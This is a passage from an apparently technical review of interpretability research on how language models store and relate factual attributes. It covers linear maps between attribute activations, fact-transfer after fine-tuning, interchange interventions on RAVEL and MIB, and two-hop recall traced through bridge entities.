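The entity parts were largely interchangeable, but an entity part from a prompt about currencies produced only 6 correct capitals and 5 largest cities. Plausibly, the entity part raises the scores of many things connected with Australia, the constant raises the scores of capitals, and Canberra scores highest because it gets both increases. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda described a similar addition for attention heads. The samples are small, and the researchers chose β after looking at some of the same entities.

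In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models for attributes of invented entities, such as the constellation of a star called Bolo-03459. The more linear the relation was for real entities, the more often the models made up an answer (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). This would fit the split between the constant and the entity part, since a constant that favours constellations could produce "Scorpius" even when the entity part contains nothing useful. The study is correlational and didn't test this mechanism.

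These results bear on Lei and Cooper's map through some simple algebra. Suppose that linear maps from the same entity activation s produce the activations for two attributes:

h_number ≈ As + a

h_group ≈ Bs + b

A linear map from h_number to h_group then exists if A preserves every difference between elements that B uses. If A erased the difference between magnesium and aluminium, for instance, nothing could recover their different groups from h_number. If it preserves what B needs, the map is

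h_group ≈ BA⁺(h_number − a) + b

where A⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A. Nothing in this calculation requires the model to look up the group by way of the atomic number. Both attributes come straight from the element.

A linear map between two attribute activations also doesn't imply a linear map from the entity to either one. If both activations contain the same complicated, non-linear function of s, a linear map can still connect them perfectly. An entity-to-attribute map describes how a model gets from magnesium to an answer. Maps between attributes describe how two sets of answers resemble each other, as do linear maps between output scores, such as those for cities and countries.

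The swapping experiment suggests an especially simple case. If A and B are nearly equal, the formula reduces to

h_group ≈ h_number + (b − a)

so adding the same constant to every element's atomic-number activation would give its group activation. A copying baseline that also adds a constant would test this.

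## From city to country: a linear map between two answers

Lei and Cooper's map connects activations, whose individual coordinates have no obvious meaning. In *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, Peng, An and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar map between logits, each of which corresponds to a word. They also taught a model new facts to test whether the map predicts how related answers change.

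Their main example uses the prompts "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". For any X, the city prompt gives a logit for each city and the country prompt gives one for each country. The map is

country logits ≈ W · (city logits) + b

Most of the results come from Llama 3 models released in 2024, with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

### Fitting the map on logits

Peng and colleagues collected common answers using GPT-4o and search engines, and kept the first token of each if it was a complete word. They excluded Brunei because the tokenizer splits it into "Br" and "unei". This left 242 cities (a few, such as Maharashtra, are regions) and 128 countries.

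For X they used 10,000 words from the model's vocabulary, half for fitting the map and half for testing it. Some of these words, like "Obama", suggest a country, but most, like "Lit", don't name a person with a home. With so many inputs, overfitting is a minor problem. Under the assumptions used earlier for the element map, overfitting would add about 5% to the unexplained variance here, whereas it more than doubled the unexplained variance for the element map.

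The entry of W for France and Paris is the predicted rise in the logit for "France" when the logit for "Paris" rises by 1 and the other 241 city logits stay the same. Holding the other logits fixed makes single entries less reliable than the prediction as a whole. If the logits for Beijing and Shanghai usually rise and fall together, the fit can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy.

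Logits are linear functions of the final activation, so a linear relationship between two final activations can also hold between their logits. But 242 city logits can't preserve everything in an activation with thousands of coordinates, so the map could miss a relationship that depends on directions that don't affect those logits.

Peng and colleagues scored the map by correlating each country's predicted and actual logits across the test words, then averaging the correlations across countries. They preferred this to comparing countries within a single prompt, where the constant b alone would produce a good score because some countries have high logits whatever X is.

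The correlation was 0.89 for city to country and 0.55 for CEO to company, which correspond to about 79% and 30% of the variance. The city-to-country correlation is surprisingly high for the final layer, given that the association Lei and Cooper reported weakens towards the output. Pairs with little real-world connection, such as city and gender, mostly had low correlations. The older GPT-2 Medium linked unrelated attributes, such as hobby and mother's name, much more strongly.

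Since most of the inputs have no true answer, these correlations measure how two sets of scores vary together for almost any word. For example, a French-looking X might raise the scores of both "Paris" and "France".

### Which weights are correct

For 42% of the cities, the largest weight is on the right country. For 67% of the countries, the city with the strongest influence is one of their own. For CEOs and companies, the figures are only 9% and 5%. Larger models had more accurate weights for cities and countries, but not for CEOs and companies.

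| City | Countries with the largest weights |
|---|---|
| Shanghai | China, Italia, Albania |
| NYC | USA, USSR, UAE |
| Oslo | CCCP (the USSR in Russian), Norway, Kosovo |
| Seattle | Uruguay, Serbia, Kosovo |
| Indianapolis | India, Indonesia, France |

The 67% probably leaves out countries with no city among the 242. Peng and colleagues also list the most influential cities for 52 countries, and only about a third of these have a correct city at the top. Iceland and Ghana have none of their own cities in the top ten. Cardiff is in the top ten for more than half of the countries, including Iceland and Cambodia. Many of the weights therefore don't represent geography.

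A map can also predict logits very well with the wrong weights. The correlation between the answers to "X+1=" and "X+2=" was 0.93, but the largest weight was wrong for every number tested. It usually connected a number to itself, so raising the logit of "3" for "X+1=" predicts a higher logit for "3" for "X+2=", where the correct answer would be 4.

### Teaching the model a new fact

When one fact changes, others often have to change with it. For example, if Rome moved from Italy to France, the Colosseum would be in France too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) calls these changes ripple effects.

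The map W describes how logits vary between words in a fixed model, so it may not describe how they change when the model learns something. Peng and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B and comparing the gradients, which measure how training pushes each logit. Multiplying the city gradients by W predicted the country gradients with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.47 for CEO to company. For strongly correlated attributes, maps fitted before post-training, the stage that turns a model into a chat assistant, still worked afterwards.

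*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) had already linked gradients to ripple effects. It reports that an edit is more likely to spread between two facts if their gradients are similar, even if the facts are logically unrelated. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) predicts this spread with less computation, from the similarity of the facts' internal representations.

In the main learning test, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B model on one attribute, such as a new city for X, and checked whether its answer for the related attribute changed to match. The table shows these results with the correlations and the share of cases in which the correct answer had the largest weight.

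| Learned → tested | Correlation | Correct largest weight | Correct transfer | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City → country | 0.89 | 42% | 53.7% | 0.78% |
| City in English → city in Spanish | 0.70 | 91% | 39.1% | 0.41% |
| X+1 → X+2 | 0.93 | 0% | 0% | 9.09% |
| X+1 → X×2 | 0.73 | 10% | 8.2% | 9.09% |
| City in English → city in Chinese | 0.58 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.41% |
| CEO → company | 0.55 | 9% | 4.3% | 1.00% |
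| Fruit → colour | 0.48 | 25% | 11.6% | 6.67% |
| Food → taste | 0.47 | 28% | 19.4% | 10.00% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that correct transfer requires both strongly correlated logits and a W that gives the right pairs large weights. Correlation alone was not enough for sums, where the model did worse than guessing because it tended to carry the same number over to the new sum.

The evidence that strong correlation is necessary is much weaker. None of the pairs combined accurate weights with a weak correlation, so the test can't show whether transfer would fail in that case. Another comparison suggests that the weights matter more than the correlation. Transfer succeeded 56% of the time for names that are complete words, such as "USA", 2% for words that are only part of a name, such as "North" in "North America", and 0% for fragments such as "Br". The correlation was almost the same in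 all three groups, between 0.85 and 0.87.

### Why Indianapolis leads to India

When the model learned that someone lives in Indianapolis, it moved towards India as the country. In the 3B model, the weight from Indianapolis was −0.05 for the USA and 0.15 for India. If training raises the logit for Indianapolis by Δ and leaves the other cities alone, the map predicts

change in log(P(India)/P(USA)) = (0.15 − (−0.05)) · Δ

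With Δ = 10, India's logit rises by 1.5 and the USA's falls by 0.5, so the odds of India over the USA grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The likely cause is spelling, since India and Indonesia have the two largest weights for Indianapolis in the 8B model.

The final answer also depends on how likely each country was before training. Helsinki had a weight of 0.42 for Finland and only 0.11 for Sweden, but the model answered Sweden because it had started well ahead. With the same Δ, Finland would gain 3.1 points on Sweden, so Sweden could stay ahead only if it had started more than 22 times as likely as Finland. A high starting probability can also lead to the correct answer when the largest weight is on the wrong country. The Indian state of Karnataka had a weight of 0.56 for Rwanda and 0.34 for India, yet the model correctly chose India.

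The probabilities before training also predict how much new facts spill over into unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found this by training models on 1,320 unusual texts and measuring the probability of each text's key words beforehand. Two changes to the training reduced the spillover by 50% to 95%.

"India" is at least the right kind of answer, a country. Lu and colleagues also found that the more linear a relation was, the more often four models' wrong answers about real entities were plausible, such as a real country (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82).

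Models can also learn to connect unrelated attributes. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained five models released in 2024 on facts about fictitious people. The training text included both a city and a language for a fifth of the people, but only a city for the rest. The researchers then tested whether the models could supply the missing languages. They measured the rank of the right answer among ten options, where 0 is best and guessing would average 4.5.

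For real pairs, such as Paris and French, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. When the researchers shuffled the languages, so that Paris might be paired with Japanese, the average rank was still between 0.19 and 2.10 in four of the models, but Qwen-2-7B did no better than chance. For invented links between sports and music, ranks were between 0.17 and 1.28. Huang and colleagues argue that the same learning process produces both useful and false inferences, depending on whether the connection in the training text holds in the real world.

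All these tests cover related attributes chosen in advance. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) examines more broadly which other correct facts an update damages.

### Do word representations carry the link?

Peng and colleagues suspected that the link between Paris and France lies in the model's word vectors, both those that represent the prompt and those used to score possible answers. To test this, they kept Llama 3's word vectors but replaced everything in between with a simple network that averaged the prompt's word vectors and passed the result through a single new feed-forward layer.

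They trained this network on 1,024 pairs of sentences that gave a city and its country for the same X. Then they trained it on only the city for 128 new values of X and checked whether it also gave the right country.

| Pairs used in training | Correct transfer |
|---|---|
| Cities and their countries | 97.66% |
| Cities and the wrong countries | 22.66% |
| First letters only (S → C for Shanghai → China) | 36.72% |
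| Countries and continents | 78.12% |
| CEOs and companies | 58.59% |
| Answers to +1 and answers to +2 | 9.38% |

The network handled real pairs far better than swapped ones, although both kinds are equally consistent. The word vectors must therefore contain information about which city belongs to which country. Peng and colleagues conclude that the model's ability to transfer facts relies heavily on these vectors.

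That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. The simple network transferred CEOs to companies in 58.59% of cases, but the full model managed only 4.3%. If good word vectors were enough, the full model should have done better. The simple network had the advantage of training on 1,024 explicit pairs, so the result shows that it can learn the link from these vectors when trained to do so, not that the full model finds countries this way. The word vectors were also trained together with the rest of the model, so they could have come to encode the connection between Paris and France while the deeper layers were learning it.

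A model can apply what it learned about one person to others even when the word vectors aren't similar. Huang and colleagues trained a single attention layer with orthogonal word vectors, so no two words were more similar than any other two. The data had four people for each of 20 city–language pairs, and the training text included the language for only one of the four. The network still learned to give the right language for the other three.

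This worked only when training adjusted two separate matrices in the attention layer, W_O and W_V, whose product determines how each input word affects the answer scores. Training the product directly as one matrix led to memorization. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the separate matrices favours a product with a small nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. A small nuclear norm favours reusing a few shared patterns, such as Paris with French, over storing each person's facts independently. For people whose language was missing from the training text, the right answer then leads every wrong one by at least

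min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train and m_test are the numbers of people per city with and without a stated language. The scale is set so that the lead is at least 1 for facts in the training text. With one person and three, the guaranteed lead for the missing languages is about 0.58. When training adjusts the product directly, all the languages get the same score.

### Where the model stores the new fact

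An explanation based only on word vectors also can't account for the effect of layers. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo 7B on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then asked it what language people in John Doe's city speak. In some runs they froze some of the model's 32 layers, so that only the others could store the new fact. The scores are average ranks, where 0 is best.

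| Frozen layers | New fact | Language question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| All (no learning) | 9.20 | 9.25 |

The model learned the person's city perfectly whether training changed only the first 24 layers or only the last 8, but its answer about the person's language changed to match only when the earlier layers were trained. If a fixed map converted city logits into language logits, the language answer would have changed equally in both cases. Feng and colleagues traced the useful changes mainly to MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name. Prompts about other attributes can use information stored there, whereas a change in the last layers may affect little beyond the answer about the city.

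Another experiment paired cities with random animals and used two made-up verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models that learned the city sentences first could later apply the rule to new people much better than models that learned the animal sentences first. Both groups trained on the same sentences and learned them equally well. Any similarity between the words "Tokyo" and "tiger" before training would have helped both groups equally, so it can't explain the difference.

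These results are consistent with the middle layers playing an important part. The word vectors could help determine that Tokyo belongs with Japan, while the earlier layers make the new fact about John Doe available to different questions. We can't tell from the logits where this happens, because they depend on all the layers. The comparison is also indirect, since the question in the freezing experiment mentioned "John Doe's city", whereas Peng and colleagues just asked for the country.

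Results from more recent models also point to the entity's activation. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, replaced real answers with arbitrary labels, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned 11 models on the labels for some places, without explaining the rule, and then tested them on others. A model trained to answer "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich if it uses its knowledge of continents. "Crab" has no natural connection to Europe, so the word vectors don't directly help the model link the two.

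Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a linear probe could read the original answer, such as Europe, at the entity's last token. Across 70 relations, the probe's score correlated with how well the labels carried over to new entities, at 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the model. The model's accuracy in recalling the original facts was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's score still correlated with transfer at 0.70 to 0.82 after controls for recall, the numbers of answers and training entities, and how often the entities appear in a large text corpus.

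The probe also helped explain some individual mistakes. If a model gave Munich the label "zebra", which stood for "Asia", Mehri and Schütze checked whether the probe had ranked Asia highly for Munich. The probe's top three answers included the model's wrong answer for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled among entities, so most errors remain unexplained. The probe could use whichever layer worked best for each relation, so the result is evidence that the entity's activation plays a role in the errors, but it doesn't show that the middle layers are the source.

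## Changing one attribute inside the model to see whether related ones change

Mehri and Schütze's probes only read activations. Changing an activation is a more direct test. If a model links a city's country to its language, replacing France with Japan inside the activation for Paris should also change French to Japanese. Otherwise, the language can stay the same.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark for such tests that covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city has a country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. Using Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, they kept 800 cities and 90 prompts on which it was right 97% of the time.

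### Moving Tokyo's continent into Paris

An interchange intervention is activation patching that replaces only part of an activation. For example, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of" and, in a separate run, "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher replaces the part of the Paris activation that supposedly holds the continent with the same part of the Tokyo activation, then lets the model finish the first prompt. If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", that part affects which continent the model names. The researcher then makes the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French".

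RAVEL turns this into three scores:

Cause = share of swaps that change the targeted attribute to the other city's value

Isolate = share of swaps that leave the answer about another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolate) / 2

A swap that did nothing would score near 100% on Isolate and near 0% on Cause, for an average of about 50%. An average near 50% is therefore no evidence that a swap worked.

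The Isolate score also counts every change to another attribute as an error, even one that follows logically from the edit. If an edit moved Paris to Japan, a model that worked out the continent from the country would also change the continent to Asia. This change would lower the score, although mediated recall predicts it.

### Learning which directions to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the directions to swap. Let R be a matrix with k rows, each a direction of length 1 at right angles to the others. Multiplying an activation by R gives its k coordinates along those directions. The swap is

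new h = h_Paris + Rᵀ(R·h_Tokyo − R·h_Paris)

In a small example, activations have three coordinates and the swap uses a single direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the activation for Paris is (1, 2, 5) and the one for Tokyo is (4, 3, 1), their components along this direction are 2.2 and 4.8. The swap adds 2.6 times the direction to the Paris activation, which gives (2.56, 4.08, 5). The new vector matches Tokyo along the chosen direction and Paris along every direction at right angles to it.

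DAS starts with random directions at one layer and one token. For each pair of training prompts, it makes the swap, lets the model finish the Paris prompt and calculates a loss:

cause loss = −log(probability of Tokyo's value)

It then adjusts R to reduce this loss, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Nothing in the loss discourages DAS from also moving the language when its target is the country. Huang and colleagues therefore added a second term in a multi-task version, MDAS. It asks about each of the other attributes after the swap and penalizes any loss of the original answer:

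MDAS loss = cause loss + average of −log(probability of Paris's value) over the other attributes

They compared these methods with several others. The Disentangle scores below are averaged over all five kinds of entity. "New entities" means training used other entities, and "new prompts" means it used the same entities in other sentences.

| Part of the activation swapped | New entities | New prompts |
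|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Selected features of a sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions found by a linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected coordinates | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Selected coordinates, multi-task | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| MDAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A sparse autoencoder represents an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Swapping its features or the probe's directions did not work clearly better than a swap that does nothing. The methods that scored above 52% were all trained on the effects of swaps, so a direction that can be used to read an attribute can't be relied on to change it.

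The probes also show the leakage problem from the element experiments. At layer 7, probes identified every city attribute perfectly when they had been trained on other sentences about the same cities. For cities not used in training, their accuracy was 78% for country, 60% for language and only 13% for longitude.

### The pairs that were hardest to separate

These are the scores for new cities, from swaps at the last token of the city's name in layer 16 of 32:

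| Attribute | DAS: Cause | DAS: Isolate | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Country | 83.8% | 30.1% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Language | 74.0% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
| Timezone | 74.0% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 92.9% |
| Latitude | 63.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% | 91.4% |
| Longitude | 56.6% | 50.3% | 46.0% | 93.1% |

DAS could usually change the country, but it changed most of the other answers too. MDAS left far more of them unchanged but made fewer successful changes. The hardest pairs to separate were country and language, and latitude and longitude. In both pairs, a subspace trained on either attribute also affected the other, even with MDAS. Language and continent were separable. The other methods that trained on labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty is unlikely to be specific to DAS.

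A pair like this can go unnoticed in the averages. If changing the country left the language intact only a third of the time but each of the other four attributes intact 95% of the time, the Isolate score would still be about 83%, close to MDAS's score.

Some of the entanglement also has mundane causes. Under DAS, changing any attribute of a city tended to change its continent and timezone. These two answers overlap, because timezones usually begin with the continent, as in "Europe/Moscow". Latitude and longitude are both numbers, and may share the general representation of size that could explain the side effects of patching birth years.

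A verb's past tense is almost the same thing as the verb itself, and neither method reliably changed it while leaving the verb's other attributes alone. For new verbs, DAS changed the past tense in 92% of cases but left the other attributes alone in only 12%. MDAS left them alone in 88% but changed the past tense in only 1%. "Sealed" is the past tense only of "seal", so the model may have no separate record of the past tense that could be changed without changing the verb.

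How easily the attributes could be separated also depended on the layer. For a city's country, the subspaces that MDAS found in early layers didn't work on new cities, but those from layer 8 onward did. The Isolate score rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 by layer 16. So at the city's own token, the attributes become easier to separate between depths of 0.25 and 0.5. This is compatible with Lei and Cooper's linear association in the middle layers, since a linear map can connect attributes that lie along different directions.

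### Newer models and a fair baseline

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the test on two 2024 models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, for *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They used the country, continent and language of cities, and tried the swap at the last token of the city's name and at the last token of the prompt. They scored each method by the share of swaps after which the model gave the expected answer. Half of the questions ask about the targeted attribute, so the answer should change. The rest ask about another attribute, and the answer should stay the same.

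Doing nothing therefore scores at least 50%, and more if the two cities often share a value. Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured this baseline in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* by swapping random subspaces. The table gives each method's score at its best layer.

| Part swapped | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
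| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Everything | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Selected coordinates | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Muratore and Mathis's method | 80 | 60 | 64 | 77 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

The random score is highest for continent because there are only six continents. An ineffective swap would score 62% if about a quarter of the city pairs were on the same continent.

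DAS achieved 61% of the possible improvement over this baseline for continent in Gemma and 55% in Llama. It achieved 33% and 27% for country, and 33% and 30% for language. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the attributes can generally be localized and separated. That is a fair description for continent, but the swaps for country and language achieved only about a third of the possible improvement.

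Averaged over all layers, DAS scored 75% for continent, 62% to 63% for language and 57% to 58% for country, so the country result in particular is close to random at many layers. Muratore and Mathis's method, which learns from the model's own answers instead of correct ones, stayed close to the random baseline at every layer on this task.

The best layer and token to intervene on depend on where the replacement activation comes from. When it came from another prompt with a question about a city, DAS isolated the country attribute in Gemma best in layers 18 and 19 of 26. Replacing the whole activation at the last token did badly in the late layers, presumably because this also carried over the answer to the other prompt's question. When the replacement came from a Wikipedia sentence with no question, scores were generally lower, and Mueller and colleagues found useful signals in the middle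 layers, at the last token of the city's name.

### When isolating language erases it

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, used MDAS to separate language from all five other city attributes in Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for the best place to intervene and chose layer 14 of 32, at the last token of the city's name. Training included five times as many pairs about language as about the other attributes. Even so, only 14.3% of swaps on held-out cities gave the expected answer.

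To find out where the method worked, Li and colleagues made every possible swap between pairs of prompts in the test set. They linked two prompts if the swap gave the right answer in both directions, then looked for groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were linked. Only about 10% of all pairs were linked, but the English-speaking cities and the Spanish-speaking cities each formed a dense group with a success rate of around 98%.

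They conclude that MDAS isolated the language by collapsing its representation into a few coarse clusters, but the evidence may be too weak to support this. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would also pass this test. If the overall score of 14.3% refers to questions about language, it may not show an effect either. The random baseline for MIB implies that 10% to 14% of city pairs share a language, so an ineffective swap would score roughly the same.

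The first RAVEL results already showed signs of this problem. On familiar cities in new sentences, MDAS left other attributes unchanged in 90.3% of cases but changed the language in only 20.0%. DAS, which has no penalty for changing other attributes, changed the language in 54.0%. The penalty may therefore push MDAS towards a subspace that has little effect on any attribute, since using such a subspace also leaves the country unchanged.

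### Failure of the model or of the method

When a search fails to separate two attributes, they may share a representation, or the search may have looked in the wrong place. RAVEL tried only the last token of each entity. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that information about an entity is not always at that token. They trained a second network to choose the tokens and the subspace for each pair of prompts, and report the best results on RAVEL at the time, using Llama 3 8B.

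The attributes may also lie along curves that no flat subspace can capture. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in a competition based on MIB improved on the existing methods with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. This shows that the scores from the first round could be improved on, but the competition covered several tasks besides cities, so it doesn't show that country and language are separable.

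More flexible methods carry the opposite risk of changing the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Sun and colleagues warn that a powerful method may inject new information into the model instead of finding what was there. Muratore and Mathis likewise mention that a subspace can alter an output through a pathway unrelated to the attribute it is named after. Size matters too, because a subspace that takes up half the activation is not a very specific representation of an attribute such as country. Huang and colleagues got good results with about 4% of the dimensions, but for most attributes the highest scores came from subspaces with 512 or 2,048 of the 4,096 dimensions.

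### Separable at one layer, derived at an earlier one

Suppose a swap at layer 16 changes the country of Paris to Japan but leaves the language as French. The two attributes are then separable at that token and layer, and the model doesn't need to recompute the language from the country in later layers. It might still have derived the language from the country by layer 16, by recognizing Paris, retrieving France, using France to find French, and storing both results along separate directions.

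This gap is serious if Llama 2 processes entities as early as Hochman and colleagues found for Llama 3.1 8B, because layer 16 would then be too late to detect one attribute being computed from another at the entity's token. Such a computation would be most likely in the early layers, where MDAS failed to find a country subspace that worked on new cities.

The rise in the Isolate score between layers 8 and 16 has two possible explanations. The model may use the country to work out other attributes in those layers, so that they change after an edit to the country at layer 8 but not after one at layer 16. Or the attributes may never be derived from each other, and simply move from overlapping directions to separate ones. Changing the country at layer 8 and then checking every layer up to 16 would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model derives the language from the country, the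 language should start out as French and become Japanese a few layers later, but if their directions overlap, it should change immediately.

If the model derived the language from the country, changing the country should change the language, but not the reverse. Huang and colleagues found effects in both directions, which fits a shared representation better than a one-way derivation. The evidence is limited because DAS is not trained to exclude directions that affect both attributes.

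A change in both attributes would not by itself show that the model derives one from the other, since the swap might have changed a general representation of "Japanese city" that underlies both. Two-step questions, which ask for one fact by way of another, test derivation more directly.

Atomic number would be a poor target for such a swap between chemical elements. Every element has a different one, so separating it from the element's identity may be as hard as separating a verb from its past tense. Group and period are more promising because many elements share them. An experimenter could try to move only the group from potassium (group 1, period 4) to magnesium (group 2, period 3), then ask for the atomic number. The model should answer "11", the atomic number of sodium (group 1, period 3), if it computes the number from group and period after the swap, and "12", magnesium's own number,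 if it retrieves the number separately.

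## Questions answered by way of another fact

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a person would probably think of John Lennon first and then of Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon its bridge entity. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* formalizes such questions as a chain of lookup functions, each applied to the result of the one before. A language model that answers without writing out any reasoning may go through the same two steps internally, or it may have learned a direct link from the song to Ono.

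### Where the intermediate answer appears

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the bridge entity in six Llama and Pythia models released in 2023 and 2024. They built 82,020 questions from Wikidata and, for each model, removed those it could answer by a shortcut. For example, they removed "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" if the model still answered "Yoko Ono" without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") or without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is").

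To read an activation, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts it into a second prompt and lets the model continue from there. The second prompt was a list of names with short descriptions, so an activation that represents Lennon should lead the model to write his name. They inserted each activation at every layer and sampled three continuations each time. One success was enough, even though a 32-layer model had 96 attempts.

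The table shows how often the bridge entity was found at the end of the first step (the token "Imagine") and how often the final answer was found at the last token ("is"). The layer numbers give the average layer at which each first appeared.

| Model (layers) | Bridge, right answers | First layer | Final answer, right answers | First layer | Bridge, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 | 41% |
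| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 | 78% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 | 61% |

Lennon first appears at an average depth of 0.14 to 0.34, depending on the model, and Ono at 0.38 to 0.51. We would expect this order if the model worked out the performer and then his spouse. The exact layers are less certain because Patchscopes sends the activation through further layers in a second run, during which the model could work out who performed "Imagine".

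Finding Lennon is also only weak evidence that the model uses him to reach the answer. The last column covers questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both steps separately, and the bridge entity appears almost as often in these cases as in the correct ones.

The order is less clear at the last token. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity there too, in 34% to 75% of the correct cases. But in three of the six models, it first became readable there at a later layer, on average, than the final answer did (35.2 against 30.7 in Llama 3 70B). These averages come from partly different questions, so they don't show that the order was reversed in any single case. Still, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) also challenges a strict hop-by-hop order. It proposes that models recall later facts partly by association with everything mentioned so far in the prompt, although it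 leaves open how much this affects the answer.

If the model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the information needed to get from him to Ono. Biran and colleagues therefore took an activation from a later layer, put it back into an earlier layer at the same token, and ran the model from there. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and token, at least one such "back-patch" produced the correct answer.

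These percentages are an upper limit on what extra layers can do. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and the researchers counted a question as fixed if any pair worked. They acknowledge that the method isn't practical, because nobody knows the right pair in advance. A comparison with equally large random disturbances would show how many answers become correct by chance. Back-patching also moves the whole activation, so it can't show that the part representing Lennon made the difference.

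### Replacing Texas with California

A more specific test must change only the intermediate answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

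The researchers first trained a replacement model in which 30 million features stand in for the neurons of the MLP layers. Each feature tends to respond to one recognizable concept. For a given prompt, the replacement model reuses the original's attention patterns and adds terms to correct for what the features miss. The researchers then traced which features strengthen which others and grouped related ones by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin".

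That diagram describes the replacement, so they tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Texas" stays largely unchanged, but "say a capital" weakens |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

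The California features came from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. This swap is close to the test of mediated recall described for magnesium at the start. The prompt still contains "Dallas", but the answer changes to match the substituted state. A further test could check whether other answers about Dallas, such as its mayor's name, stay the same after the swap.

The suppression experiments add some evidence that the model also relies on these features in an ordinary run. But Lindsey and colleagues set the features to a negative multiple of their normal value rather than to zero. The model would rarely encounter such values, so we can't infer from the size of the effect how much "Austin" normally depends on "Texas". Swaps that replaced Texas with something other than a US state also needed a stronger intervention.

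They also report that the two-step route "coexists alongside" a shortcut, so part of the support for "Austin" doesn't pass through Texas. It is unclear how common either route is, because their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published a selection of the successes. The Dallas case shows that a language model can recall one fact by way of another, but we need larger sets of questions to find out how often models do so.

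### Direct routes

In the Dallas prompt, the words "the state containing" specify the intermediate step. A prompt about magnesium's group doesn't mention its atomic number, so a model would have to recall the number without being told to. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) study a case closer to the magnesium one in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* Their prompts contain ten examples of inputs and outputs, such as song titles and years, followed by a new input. For "Heartbreak Hotel", the model has to answer "1935", the year Elvis Presley was born, although the prompt doesn't mention singers or births.

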